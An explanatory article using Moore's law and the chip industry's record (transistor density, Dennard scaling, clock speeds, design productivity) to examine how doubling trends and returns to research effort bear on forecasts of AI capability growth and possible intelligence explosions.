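# Moore's-law-style doubling in chip design as a model for AI capability growth, and its limits

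## What a doubling trend measures: output, effort and output per unit of effort

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, usually given as two years. The pattern held long enough that people well outside the chip industry came to treat it as the standard example of exponential progress. Some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) cite it as a precedent for extrapolating AI's own upward trends. Others use the chip record to work out what might happen if AI systems took over the research that improves AI. For both uses, it matters what was doubling and how much effort people put in to keep it doubling.

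A transistor is a tiny electrical switch in which a voltage at one terminal turns the current between two others on or off. Engineers wire a handful together to make a circuit that adds two binary digits or stores one. A chip is a small piece of silicon that holds many of these circuits. Chips had a few thousand transistors in the early 1970s and have tens of billions today.

Designing a chip and manufacturing it are separate jobs, often done by separate companies. Designers decide what the circuits should do and describe them in code. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns that description into a layout, the exact pattern of every layer of the chip. The designers check that the design meets its specification (verification) and send the finished files to the factory (tape-out), which prints the pattern onto silicon discs. The design work happens once, however many copies the factory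 makes. Manufacturing progress mostly means smaller transistors, so more fit on a chip. Design progress means that one engineer can finish more circuitry in a year, which engineers call higher design productivity. A new manufacturing process may make room for twice as many transistors even when the design team can't design enough circuitry to use them on schedule.

### The arithmetic of doubling

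Economists tend to quote growth as a yearly rate, while engineers tend to quote a doubling time. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by the growth rate. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) puts Moore's law at 35% a year, which gives a doubling time of just under two years.

The 35% here is a continuous rate, meaning that growth compounds at every instant, so the total is about 42% higher after a year. Treating it as an annual rate gives a doubling time of 2.3 years, which is too long, and understates growth over forty years by a factor of seven.

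Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, or about a thousand, and twenty multiply it by about a million. A thousandfold increase therefore takes about twenty years if the doubling time is two years, and about five years if it is six months. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, anything with a constant doubling time appears as a straight line, which makes such trends easy to spot and tempting to extend.

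### What the ruler leaves out

A hypothetical laboratory improves a device whose performance score starts at 1 and doubles every two years. To keep up this pace, the laboratory also doubles its staff every two years.

| Years | Researchers | Researcher-years of work | Score at the end | Doublings per 100 researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 10 | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| 2–4 | 20 | 40 | 4 | 2.5 |
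| 4–6 | 40 | 80 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 6–8 | 80 | 160 | 16 | 0.63 |

Output and effort both double on schedule by calendar year, while output per unit of effort, in the last column, halves every two years. The steady doubling of the score depends on hiring, though a chart of the score alone would make it look like a law of nature. If the money for new staff runs out after year 2 and the laboratory stays at ten people, the next doubling, which needs 40 researcher-years, takes four years, and the one after that takes eight. Progress slows because hiring has stopped, while the device and the science behind it are the same as before.

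Chips are a real case of this kind. Bloom and colleagues found that the steady doubling in chips depended on an enormous increase in research. They compare this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where it takes all the running you can do to stay in one place.

Output per unit of effort depends on how output is counted. If the laboratory's output is counted in points of score instead of doublings, it gained 1 point from 20 researcher-years, then 2 points from 40, then 4 from 80, so its researchers are exactly as productive as they ever were. Bloom and colleagues count proportional gains, and define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort spent on it. They concede that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Their measure is the right one for judging a doubling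 trend, because a doubling is a proportional gain. Design productivity, however, is normally measured in transistors per designer-year, which is like counting points, so it can rise for decades in an industry whose research productivity is falling.

Effort is also hard to measure. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. Without that step, rising wages alone would look like falling productivity. Deciding whose research to count is harder. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods from the research group Epoch AI, quote Bloom and colleagues, who had to abandon the falling price of light as a case because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to it and nobody could say which laboratories to count. Computer chess has the same problem. One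 could count the few people who write the leading chess programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count starts near zero and can grow far faster, which makes the returns to effort look worse.

### The research equation

Economists put these quantities together in an equation that goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. In the notation of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it is:

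dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as the laboratory's score or the number of transistors on a chip. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast that level is rising. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets how much each of them gets done.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for "stepping on toes", which is when researchers repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If it is 0.75, doubling them multiplies progress by only 1.68.

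The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find, or "fishing out". Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left-hand side into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

With β at 1, every doubling of A halves a given team's growth rate. With β at 0.5, every doubling cuts it by about 29%. With β at 0, past progress has no effect on the growth rate, so a fixed team produces steady exponential growth forever. Bloom and colleagues report that the great majority of recent papers on economic growth had assumed this last case. The invented laboratory follows the equation exactly, with λ and β both equal to 1.

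Nobody has a settled value for λ. Bloom and colleagues set it to 1 for their main results and note that it probably depends on speed: doubling a field's staff within a year should cause more duplication than doubling it over a decade. (A sudden arrival of automated researchers would be a very abrupt doubling indeed.)

What matters most for forecasting is the ratio of the two exponents. Suppose A and L both grow at steady rates. Then the growth rate on the left of the second equation is constant, so the right-hand side has to be constant too. But L^λ is growing, at λ times the growth rate of L, while A^(−β) is shrinking, at β times the growth rate of A. The two have to cancel:

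λ × (growth rate of L) = β × (growth rate of A)

Rearranged, this gives:

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of L)

The returns to research effort, r, is the number of times output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In steady exponential growth, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as yearly effort, so either can be used. In the laboratory example, score and staff double together, so r is 1. If the staff had needed to double only every four years to produce the same scores, r would be 2.

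In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) applies the same reasoning to whole economies, where long-run growth depends on how fast research effort grows. He argues that US growth has been well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years, helped by rising education and a rising share of resources going into research. Neither can rise indefinitely, but a chart of output by calendar year doesn't show these limits.

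Dividing one growth rate by another is a crude method. Erdil and colleagues recommend it only for rough estimates and warn that it can mislead when λ is small or growth is unsteady. Better methods need better data. They often found that no measure of research effort fitted the record of progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. Effort surely does make a difference, so the available data series are probably poor, and any published value of r should have wide error bars.

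### When the technology does the research

So far people have supplied L. Now suppose the researchers are AI programs, and A is the efficiency with which they run. On a fixed stock of computers C, doubling the efficiency doubles the number of researchers, so L = C · A. Ord substitutes this into the equation, and the growth rate becomes:

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Everything now turns on whether λ is larger than β. If it is, r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If λ is smaller, r is below 1 and each doubling takes longer. At exactly 1 the pace never changes. The invented laboratory sits on this boundary: if its own device supplied the staff, every number in the table would stay the same. (Readers who go on to Ord's paper should know that the r there stands for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 in exactly the same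 cases.)

A toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers efficiency doubles, so that two researchers can run on the same machines. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (6, then 18), r is about 0.63. The doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only one and a half times as many papers, r is about 1.7. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and they keep shortening so that infinitely many would fit within eight months.

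Research gets harder at every step in both versions. Progress still accelerates if the workforce grows by more than the work needed for a doubling does, so the fact that ideas are getting harder to find is not by itself an argument against acceleration.

Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. Forethought calculates that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, a roughly thirtyfold improvement would take a bit under a year.

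The infinity at month eight is a sign that the model no longer applies. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the real quantity to become infinite, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that r must eventually drop below 1 as progress runs into computational and physical limits. They also urge caution about borrowing r from other fields, because when the computers stay fixed, only labour grows, and the relevant r is lower than one that also counts growing equipment budgets.

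### Exponentials and S-curves

Limits bring up the oldest worry about doubling trends, that the exponential is really the bottom of an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off. Ord gives the standard equation for one:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The first term alone gives exponential growth at rate k. The second term slows growth and stops it at a ceiling K. While A is small, the second term is negligible because A² divided by a very large K is close to zero.

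If the ceiling is 1,000, A starts at 1, and k is set so that the first doubling takes two years, then the sixth doubling takes 2.1 years, the eighth 2.5, the ninth 3.2, and the tenth never happens. After twelve years, an observer has seen six doublings at a nearly constant pace, and A has covered only about 6% of the distance to the ceiling. With any noise in the measurements, the observer could not use those data to tell a ceiling of 1,000 from a ceiling of a billion. Ord does not count this against exponential models, or even accelerating ones, as long as they aren't expected to hold forever. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude away, the model may hold for all the progress that anyone cares about.

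A slowdown in the trend is also ambiguous. The technology may be nearing its limit, or hiring may have stopped, as in the laboratory example, where there was still plenty to discover. Output by calendar year looks much the same in either case, and only a record of effort can distinguish them.

AI forecasts differ in which quantity they extrapolate, sometimes within one paper. Chan and colleagues extrapolate the growth over time in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and project tasks of several months by mid-2028. That works if the spending, staff and computers behind the trend keep growing much as they have. The same paper also uses estimates of r to calculate how much progress would speed up once AI did all the research. That calculation doesn't depend on a hiring plan, but r has to keep its value across technology that nobody has yet seen. So when someone offers the chip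 record as a guide to AI, it matters whether the forecast extrapolates output by calendar year, effort by calendar year, or output per unit of effort.

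## Transistor counts and clock speeds: one trend slowed, the other stopped

Moore's law began as a magazine article about costs. *Electronics* magazine asked Gordon Moore, who ran research at the early Californian chip company Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the industry's next ten years. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) discusses how many components of every kind (resistors and capacitors as well as transistors) it made economic sense to put on one chip.

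Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, so each one gets cheaper. But a bigger circuit is also more likely to contain a defect that ruins it, so past some point the cost per component rises again. In 1965, Moore put the cost per component at its lowest with 50 components on a chip. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost each, and 65,000 by 1975. It had been doubling roughly every year, and he saw no reason for that to change within a decade.

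In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled that his line began with a single transistor in 1959, passed through a few Fairchild circuits, and ended with a chip of about sixty components that was still in the laboratory. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, lithography specialist Chris Mack counts five points in all and puts the last at 64 components, which is six doublings in six years. Ten more years at that rate, to 1975, would give 65,536 components. By then Intel had a memory chip with about 32,000, so the thousandfold extrapolation was too high by about a factor of two.

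### Three sources of growth, one nearly used up

*Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) split the curve's growth since 1959 into three parts. The last column of the table restates Moore's factors as doublings.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Components per chip multiplied by | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5 |
| Cleverer circuits and devices | about 100 | 6.7 |
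| All three together | about 65,000 | 16 |

"Cleverness" was the largest of the three. It mostly meant removing wasted area, such as the strips that kept neighbouring components from interfering. Intel's newest memory design packed its storage cells side by side with almost no waste left, so Moore expected at most one more factor of four from cleverness. After that, growth would have to come from larger chips and finer lines, and he forecast a doubling every two years.

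His own figures imply something a little faster. Larger chips and finer lines account for 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 21 months. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, admitted that he had rounded their share down to half, and that the industry had since kept closer to the unrounded figure. He also got the date wrong. He expected yearly doubling to last another five years, because he knew which memory chips Intel had coming. Those chips turned out to lose data when stray radiation from their own packaging hit them, Intel never sold them, and the slope changed at once. (The popular 18-month version isn't his. "I never said 18 months," he told an interviewer in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*.)

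Moore's 1975 forecast is less famous than his 1965 forecast, but it was better. Extending the existing trend in 1975 would have predicted another decade of yearly doubling, giving a figure for 1985 that was about 32 times too high. Moore predicted the slowdown because he had examined the sources of growth and how much more each could contribute.

### A forecast that firms worked to fulfil

Moore thought of a chip company as a seller of real estate. He estimated that the price of finished silicon had stayed near a billion dollars an acre throughout his career. A company a generation behind therefore got about the same price for the same area of silicon with half as many transistors on it, and no company could afford that for long. "People know they have to stay on that curve to remain competitive," he told Scientific American, and he called the law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

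No chip maker could keep pace with Moore's law alone. Each new generation of manufacturing technology, called a process node, needed new machines to print the pattern, new light-sensitive chemicals and new measuring equipment. Most of these came from other companies, and all were needed in the same year, so a supplier who was ready early had no customers. From 1992 the industry coordinated this work by writing a roadmap that set out what each part of the technology had to achieve and by when, and marked the unsolved problems.

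Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, links the roadmap to a faster pace of new nodes. SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, had a budget of $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. In 1992 it set out to cut the time between nodes from three years to two. The 1994 roadmap still assumed three, but the next node arrived a year early, and the 1997 edition adopted the two-year interval. Companies in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan then joined the roadmap effort. In the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), Robert Doering of Texas Instruments counted about 200 participants in the United States alone, almost half from chip makers and about 30% from their suppliers.

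Some firms wanted to go back to a slower cycle because a two-year cycle was ruinously expensive. According to Flamm, none did, since a rival might not slow down too. Moore describes the same dynamic, saying that once companies noticed that a new generation came every three years, they tried to produce one every two to get ahead.

The doubling time was partly a target, since the interval between nodes went from three years to two after the industry decided that it should. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a business history, gives the forecast a large role in setting the pace. It argues that Moore and his associates promoted the law deliberately, because Intel could stay on it only if other companies built the necessary materials and equipment. Flamm is more cautious and points out that competition was intensifying everywhere in the 1990s, which would have pushed firms to hurry anyway.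 The two effects are hard to separate because there is no chip industry without a roadmap to compare with. Meeting the target also required increasingly expensive equipment. A production tool cost about $12,000 in 1968, and in 1995 Moore expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years. He had come to think that finance would set the rate of progress.

### Why shrinking used to improve everything

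Money could buy this pace because, for about thirty years, smaller transistors were better in every way that mattered. A rule called Dennard scaling explains why. In a MOSFET, the type of transistor in nearly all modern chips, an electrode called the gate applies the controlling voltage through a thin insulating layer. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) proposed reducing every dimension of this device, including the thickness of the insulator, and every voltage by the same factor. They built a version at one-fifth scale, and its electrical curves closely matched those of the full-sized device once they had rescaled voltage and current by five.

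The usual step from one node to the next was a shrink to 0.7 times the old size. Current also falls to 0.7, and the rest follows:

| Quantity | Calculation | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a transistor | 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Transistors per unit of area | 1 ÷ 0.49 | 2.04 |
| Capacitance (charge needed per volt) | area ÷ insulator thickness = 0.49 ÷ 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Switching time | capacitance × voltage ÷ current | 0.7 |
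| Possible clock speed | 1 ÷ 0.7 | 1.43 |
| Energy per switch | capacitance × voltage² = 0.7 × 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Power per transistor | energy per switch × clock speed | 0.49 |
| Power per unit of area | 0.49 × 2.04 | 1 |

Under Dennard scaling, a chip with twice as many transistors, each switching 43% faster, gives off the same heat as before. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that transistor counts could not have grown for so many decades without this scaling, because a chip that kept gaining transistors would eventually melt unless each one used less power.

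The industry never followed the rule exactly. The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) notes that supply voltages stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s for compatibility with other equipment, and that power per unit of area rose slowly even when voltages were falling. Cooling systems had enough spare capacity to handle the increase for a while.

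### Leakage, and the end of rising clock speeds

The 1974 paper identifies the part of the transistor's behaviour that would not scale. A transistor turns on when the gate voltage passes a threshold, but a little current still leaks through below it. This leakage falls tenfold with each fixed drop in gate voltage below the threshold. The size of that drop depends on temperature and does not shrink with the transistor.

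If the threshold is 0.4 volts and every 0.1 volts below it cuts the current tenfold, a transistor with its gate at zero leaks a ten-thousandth of the current at the threshold. Scaling the threshold by 0.7, to 0.28 volts, makes the leak about sixteen times as large, and a second generation of scaling makes it more than a hundred times as large. This hardly matters for a chip with a few thousand transistors, but a chip with hundreds of millions wastes a large part of its power on transistors that are supposed to be off. Dennard and colleagues pointed out that cooling the device in proportion would restore the scaling, but a single 0.7 step would take it from room temperature to about −60°C, and the cold would upset other parts of the scaling rule. They concluded that designers would have to accept the leak.

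Lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold doesn't work well either, because a transistor's drive current depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. So supply voltages stalled at around one volt in the early 2000s. Current also leaked through the insulator under the gate. Doering described an experimental Intel transistor whose insulator was less than three atomic layers thick, thin enough for electrons to tunnel through. Manufacturers later got around this problem by using other insulating materials, but they had no comparable fix for the leakage below the threshold.

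If voltage is fixed in the table's calculations, energy per switch falls only to 0.7 times its previous value with each generation. If the clock still speeds up by 43%, power per transistor stays the same and power per unit of area doubles. Even if the clock speed doesn't change, power per unit of area rises by 43%.

Clock speeds stopped doubling almost at once. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade At The Ceiling* (2014) dates the limit to an Intel Pentium 4 of November 2004, which ran at 3.8 gigahertz (billions of cycles a second) and gave off up to 115 watts. Predictions made in 2002 had put clock speeds at 30 gigahertz by 2010. In 2024 the fastest desktop processors reached about 6 gigahertz, in short bursts, whereas doubling every two years from 2004 would have brought them to nearly 4,000.

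There had also been warning signs in what drove this trend. In *Lithography-Induced Limits to Scaling of Design Quality*, the chip-design researcher Andrew Kahng reviews the clock speeds projected in successive roadmaps. At first, the projected speeds rose by 41% a year, doubling every two years. Part of this growth came from faster transistors, and the rest came from pipelining, which splits each instruction into more and shorter steps so that the clock can tick faster. When shorter steps offered no further gain, growth fell to the 17% a year that the transistors alone could provide. After power reached the limit of what a desktop or a phone could tolerate, growth fell to 8% a year, a doubling time of nine years. Pipelining, like the cleverness that had raised component counts, was a large contributor that could run out while other sources of growth continued.

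Specialists saw the leakage problem coming. A forum comment titled *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* cites a 1995 paper, co-written by Dennard, that discussed both kinds of leak and judged them manageable until about 2004, which was almost exactly right. Nobody knew then whether the industry could find a way around the problem, and it turned out that it couldn't. But it had overcome earlier limits for years, which gave good reason for hope. Doering recalled that when he joined Texas Instruments, engineers expected printing with light to fail at line widths of about one micrometre. It was still working at a tenth of that.

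### More cores and specialised circuits

Designers still got more transistors with each generation. Until the mid-2000s, they had used many of them to make a single core, the part of a processor that carries out a program's instructions, more elaborate. Under Pollack's rule, named after the Intel engineer Fred Pollack, a core's performance rises roughly with the square root of the number of transistors in it, so doubling the transistors makes it about 41% faster. Together with a 43% faster clock, that made programs run about twice as fast with every generation without being rewritten. Once clock speeds stopped rising, only the 41% gain from the extra transistors remained.

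The same rule suggests using extra transistors to add cores instead of enlarging one. With four times the transistors, one large core does about twice the work, while four cores of the original size do four times the work for roughly the same power. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) attributes the industry's move to parallel processors to these power limits.

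Extra cores help only if the work can be divided among them, however. If a tenth of a program must run in sequence, no number of cores can make the whole program more than ten times faster. Ordinary software often has this problem. Graphics and neural networks have it much less, and in neural networks most of the work is multiplying and adding large grids of numbers that don't depend on one another. Accelerators, the chips that specialise in such work, leave out much of the circuitry that a general-purpose core uses to predict and reorder its instructions, and use the space for arithmetic. AI therefore kept getting large gains from new chips after programs such as word processors had stopped running noticeably faster on them.

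### The density gap after 2008

The number of transistors per unit of area kept rising after 2005, but more slowly than the two-year rule requires. Chan, Kahng and colleagues, in *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*, compared the roadmap's model with teardowns of real chips by an analysis firm, from the 65-nanometre node to the 20-nanometre one. Since 2008, they found, each node had raised the density of actual products by a factor of only 1.6. (Kahng's own paper dates the change to 2007.)

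Growth by a factor of 1.6 every two years means doubling every 2.9 years. Over five nodes, that is a tenfold increase, compared with 32-fold at the old rate.

The loss doesn't seem to come from the smallest building blocks, which shrank on schedule while finished chips did not. In the teardowns, measured in squares of the minimum feature size, a memory cell took up the same area at every node and a simple logic gate took up slightly less over time. Kahng blames much of the difference on safety margins, since designers leave extra room for manufacturing variation, ageing and the pessimism of their checking software. Some of it comes from printing a layer in two passes when its lines are too fine for one, which restricts where things can go. He calls the result a design capability gap because better design methods could close part of it.

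The lines then began to shrink more slowly. The 2011 roadmap had projected that half the spacing of the finest wires would reach 27 nanometres in 2013. The 2013 edition revised that figure to 40, and Kahng reported that the next two nodes would probably take three years each. If density increases 1.6 times per three-year node, it doubles every 4.4 years. The shared target had once pushed the industry ahead of schedule, but it was now being delayed to match the industry's slower progress. In 2016 the organisers published what they planned as the last edition, and a broader roadmap for devices and systems replaced it, as *Looking to the Future* reported at the time.

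### Where chips stand in 2025 and 2026

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production at its 2-nanometre node in late 2025. The name no longer refers to the size of anything on the chip. By TSMC's own figures, the node fits about 15% more transistors into a given area than its predecessor, and runs 10 to 15% faster at the same power or uses 25 to 30% less power at the same speed. Kahng was already describing similar gains in 2014, when he wrote of a "20-20-20" world of 20% improvements in speed, power and density. Memory cells have shrunk less than logic, and hardly at all between TSMC's 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre nodes.

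Cost per transistor is harder to determine because TSMC doesn't publish its prices. Mack estimated that in the decade to 2015, manufacturing cost per unit of area rose about 10% a year while area per transistor fell about 25% a year, making each transistor about 17% cheaper annually. Doering had reported a roadmap projection of an 18% annual decline. Mack thought the decline might end in 2015. If cost per unit of area were still rising 10% a year, a node that arrived after two years with only 15% more density would make each transistor about 5% more expensive. Press estimates of recent price rises vary too much to show whether this has happened.

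The price of AI computing has kept falling. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the performance per dollar of AI chips was improving by around 30% a year, doubling about every 2.6 years. The estimate uses selling prices, which include the chip designer's profit, so it may not closely track the cost of making the chips.

Nvidia is the main designer of AI chips. According to *Looking to the Future*, its 2016 P100 had 15 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres of silicon and used around 250 watts. Its 2022 H100 had 80 billion on 814 square millimetres and used up to 700 watts. Density therefore quadrupled in six years, doubling every three, which is roughly in line with Kahng's factor of 1.6. Power per unit of area also doubled, which is consistent with the end of Dennard scaling.

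### Does Moore's law "continue"?

The next chip in the series, the B200 of 2024, has 208 billion transistors. That is a doubling every 2.1 years since 2016, roughly in line with Moore's law. But the B200 is two pieces of silicon joined in one package, each near the largest size that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The number of transistors on a single piece doubled every 2.9 years.

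People in the industry disagree in much the same way about whether Moore's law is over. According to doc.surf's *Moore's law*, in September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang considered it dead, while Pat Gelsinger of Intel, which was raising money for factories at the time, took the opposite view. In a Data Center Knowledge article, the engineer Shekhar Borkar treats the move to several cores as another way of continuing the performance trend. Mack thinks the law is "morphing" and not over. He describes a series of laws under one name: first more components per chip, then cheaper transistors, and in future new functions such as sensors on the same chip.

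There are good arguments for measuring chip progress by computation per dollar instead of transistor density. Moore changed the measure himself. In 1965 he counted components on chips of the size that minimized cost per component, and by 1975 he was plotting the most complex chips available. Much of his original trend came from clever design, so it is reasonable to count clever design now. Kahng holds that Moore's law has always been about cost, and that density is one of several proxies for value. Computation per dollar is also far more useful than transistors per square millimetre for estimating how much computation an AI company can buy in 2028.

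Chips have dozens of measurable properties, and at any moment some of them will be growing exponentially. Anyone who picks the measure after looking at the charts will always find that Moore's law continues. Used this way, the law can't be wrong, so it doesn't help with forecasting. Moore joked in 1995 that his law had come to mean almost anything in the industry that makes a straight line on semi-logarithmic paper.

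A new measure also depends on different sources of improvement, which can run out sooner. In 2023 Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, broke down a thousandfold gain in a single chip's AI performance over ten years, as Moore had done for component counts. He attributed a factor of 16 to simpler number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 2 to skipping zeros and 2.5 to better manufacturing. Manufacturing therefore accounted for 1.3 of the ten doublings and simpler number formats for four. The gain from simpler formats came mostly from storing each number in fewer bits. Formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 4, and can halve only twice more before reaching a single bit. Moore described a very similar position in 1975, when chips had almost no wasted area left to eliminate.

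Transistor counts are still growing. Nvidia's Rubin chip, announced in January 2026, has 1.6 times as many transistors as its predecessor and, by the company's figures, five times the peak speed on low-precision AI arithmetic. The speedup would be far smaller for someone running a database.

The claim that Moore's law continues is true of performance on AI workloads, false of density at the two-year rate, and unproven for cost per transistor. Performance is reasonable to forecast, provided the forecaster doesn't base their confidence on the fifty-year density record. The old version of the law was worth extrapolating because it was regular, and Mack concedes that the newest version lacks a "regular, predictable road map".

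## Circuits per designer: the design productivity gap of the 1990s and 2000s

In 1997 the chip makers' consortium SEMATECH warned that chip design was falling behind manufacturing. Manufacturing capability was growing by about 40% a year but design productivity by only about 20%, as the verification specialist Harry Foster recalled in *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (Foster, 2013).

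Over ten years, 40% a year compounds to a 29-fold increase and 20% a year to a sixfold one. A company that wanted to use every new transistor without lengthening its schedule would need almost five times as many designers at the end of the decade as at the start.

That multiple depends heavily on the first growth rate, and people at SEMATECH did not always use the same one. In Spencer and Seitz (1997), *Engines of Progress*, SEMATECH's William Spencer described a "design productivity crisis" and showed a March 1996 chart in which chip complexity grew by roughly 60% a year. He said the consensus among design experts in industry, government and universities was that the gap was growing. Yet in the same talk he expected transistors per chip to rise from 10 million in 1995 to nearly 50 million in 2001, or about 31% a year.

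| Growth in circuitry per chip | Increase in ten years | Increase in designers needed, if productivity grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 31% a year (Spencer's transistor counts) | 15-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 40% a year (SEMATECH's 1997 warning) | 29-fold | 4.7-fold |
| 60% a year (the 1996 chart) | 110-fold | 18-fold |

An industry growing as fast as the chip industry did in the 1990s could plausibly hire 2.4 times as many designers, but not 18 times as many. Growth of 60% a year is a doubling every 18 months, which is faster than transistor counts had grown since the mid-1970s, though "complexity" may have meant more than a transistor count.

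### From drawing transistors to reusing blocks

Spencer's co-author Charles Seitz showed the same audience what designers faced, using a colour-coded plot of the wiring layers in a patch of chip a quarter of a millimetre on a side. A state-of-the-art chip was about two centimetres on a side, so showing all of it would have taken 6,400 such plots.

Early designers drew all of this by hand. Simple design rules for the width and spacing of lines made the job possible for engineers who knew little about the factory. Standard cells then removed most of the drawing. A specialist draws each common gate (a circuit of a few transistors that performs one step of logic) once, at a fixed height, and other engineers line up copies in rows. With logic synthesis, designers no longer had to choose the gates either. They write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies the values that move between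 the chip's storage elements on each clock tick, and software finds a set of gates to carry out those transfers.

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the worldwide successor to the American roadmap of the 1990s, provides the most detailed record of what came next. Its design group asked the market researchers Gartner/Dataquest how many gates a designer could complete in a year. They gave a figure of 4,000 gates, or about 16,000 transistors, for 1990, the year to which the group dates the RTL method. The record therefore does not measure the gains from design rules, standard cells or synthesis. The table combines the figures from ITRS's *Design* (2001) with later ones from ITRS's *Design* (2011), and its last column expresses each gain in doublings.

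| Year | Advance | Gain | Gates per designer-year | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | | 4,000 | |
| 1993 | Placement and routing by the design team | 38.9% | 5,550 | 0.5 |
| 1995 | "Tall-thin" engineers | 63.6% | 9,090 | 0.7 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 340% | 40,000 | 2.1 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 38.9% | 56,000 | 0.5 |
| 2001 | Integrated implementation software | 63.6% | 91,000 | 0.7 |
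| 2003 | Integrated verification software | 37.5% | 125,000 | 0.5 |
| 2005 | Design above the register-transfer level | 60% | 200,000 | 0.7 |
| 2007 | Reuse of very large blocks | 200% | 600,000 | 1.6 |
| 2009 | Many identical cores | 100% | 1,200,000 | 1.0 |

Placement software decides where each gate goes, and routing software draws the wires between them. The 1993 gain came from moving this work from the chip manufacturer to the design team, which could then fix problems without sending files back and forth. The "tall-thin" engineer reflected a change in the division of labour, with one person taking a block from code to finished layout. The 2001 software combined synthesis, placement and routing. This helped because long wires had become a large source of delay, and a program can't choose gates well without information about how far apart they will be.

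With reuse, a team takes a block that someone has already designed and checked, such as a small processor, and connects it to the rest of the chip. In 1997, small blocks had 2,500 to 75,000 gates, large ones had up to a million, and very large ones had more.

The verification software of 2003 combined simulators, which run a design on trial inputs, with formal tools, which prove that it behaves correctly for every possible input. Two years later, designers could start at a level above RTL, describing what the whole system should do before deciding which parts would be hardware and which software. (AI-based design tools came later and are not on the list.)

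The gains add up to 8.2 doublings in 19 years. Reusing blocks accounts for 4.2 of them and filling a chip with copies of one core accounts for another, so most of the growth in circuits per designer came from reusing or copying existing designs. Better software and working methods account for the remaining three, or about one doubling every six years. This slower rate is the more relevant precedent for tools that make engineers better at new work.

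The percentages are also less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Gains of 38.9% and 63.6% each appear twice, six years apart, for changes that have little in common. In 2001, ITRS expected a 37.5% gain in 2003 from an "intelligent testbench". A test bench is the code that feeds inputs to a simulated design and checks the outputs, and this one would also divide up the checking automatically. In the 2011 edition, the intelligent testbench was dated 2012 and had its own 37.5% gain. The table still listed a 37.5% gain for 2003, but credited it to integrated verification software. The 60% forecast for 2005 also reappears unchanged as history, and real measurements are unlikely to have matched the forecasts so exactly.

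### Pricing a chip that nobody would have designed

The ITRS design group used these figures to estimate what better design methods were worth. Its reference chip for 2001 was the processor of a handheld organiser, with 3 million logic gates. At 91,000 gates per designer-year, the chip needs 33 designer-years. In the group's model, each designer-year costs about $457,000, including salary, overheads and software licences, so the design costs $15 million. At the 1990 rate of 4,000 gates, the same chip would need 750 designer-years and cost $342 million.

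The second figure is 23 times the first. Both calculations use the same price for a designer-year, so the cost ratio repeats the productivity ratio and is not independent evidence of progress.

The 23-fold gain is measured from productivity in 1990, so it took eleven years. That is a doubling every 29 months, which matches the 32.8% annual growth that ITRS reports. ITRS credits the saving to advances made between 1993 and 2001, but counting only those eight years would make the doubling time too short, at 21 months.

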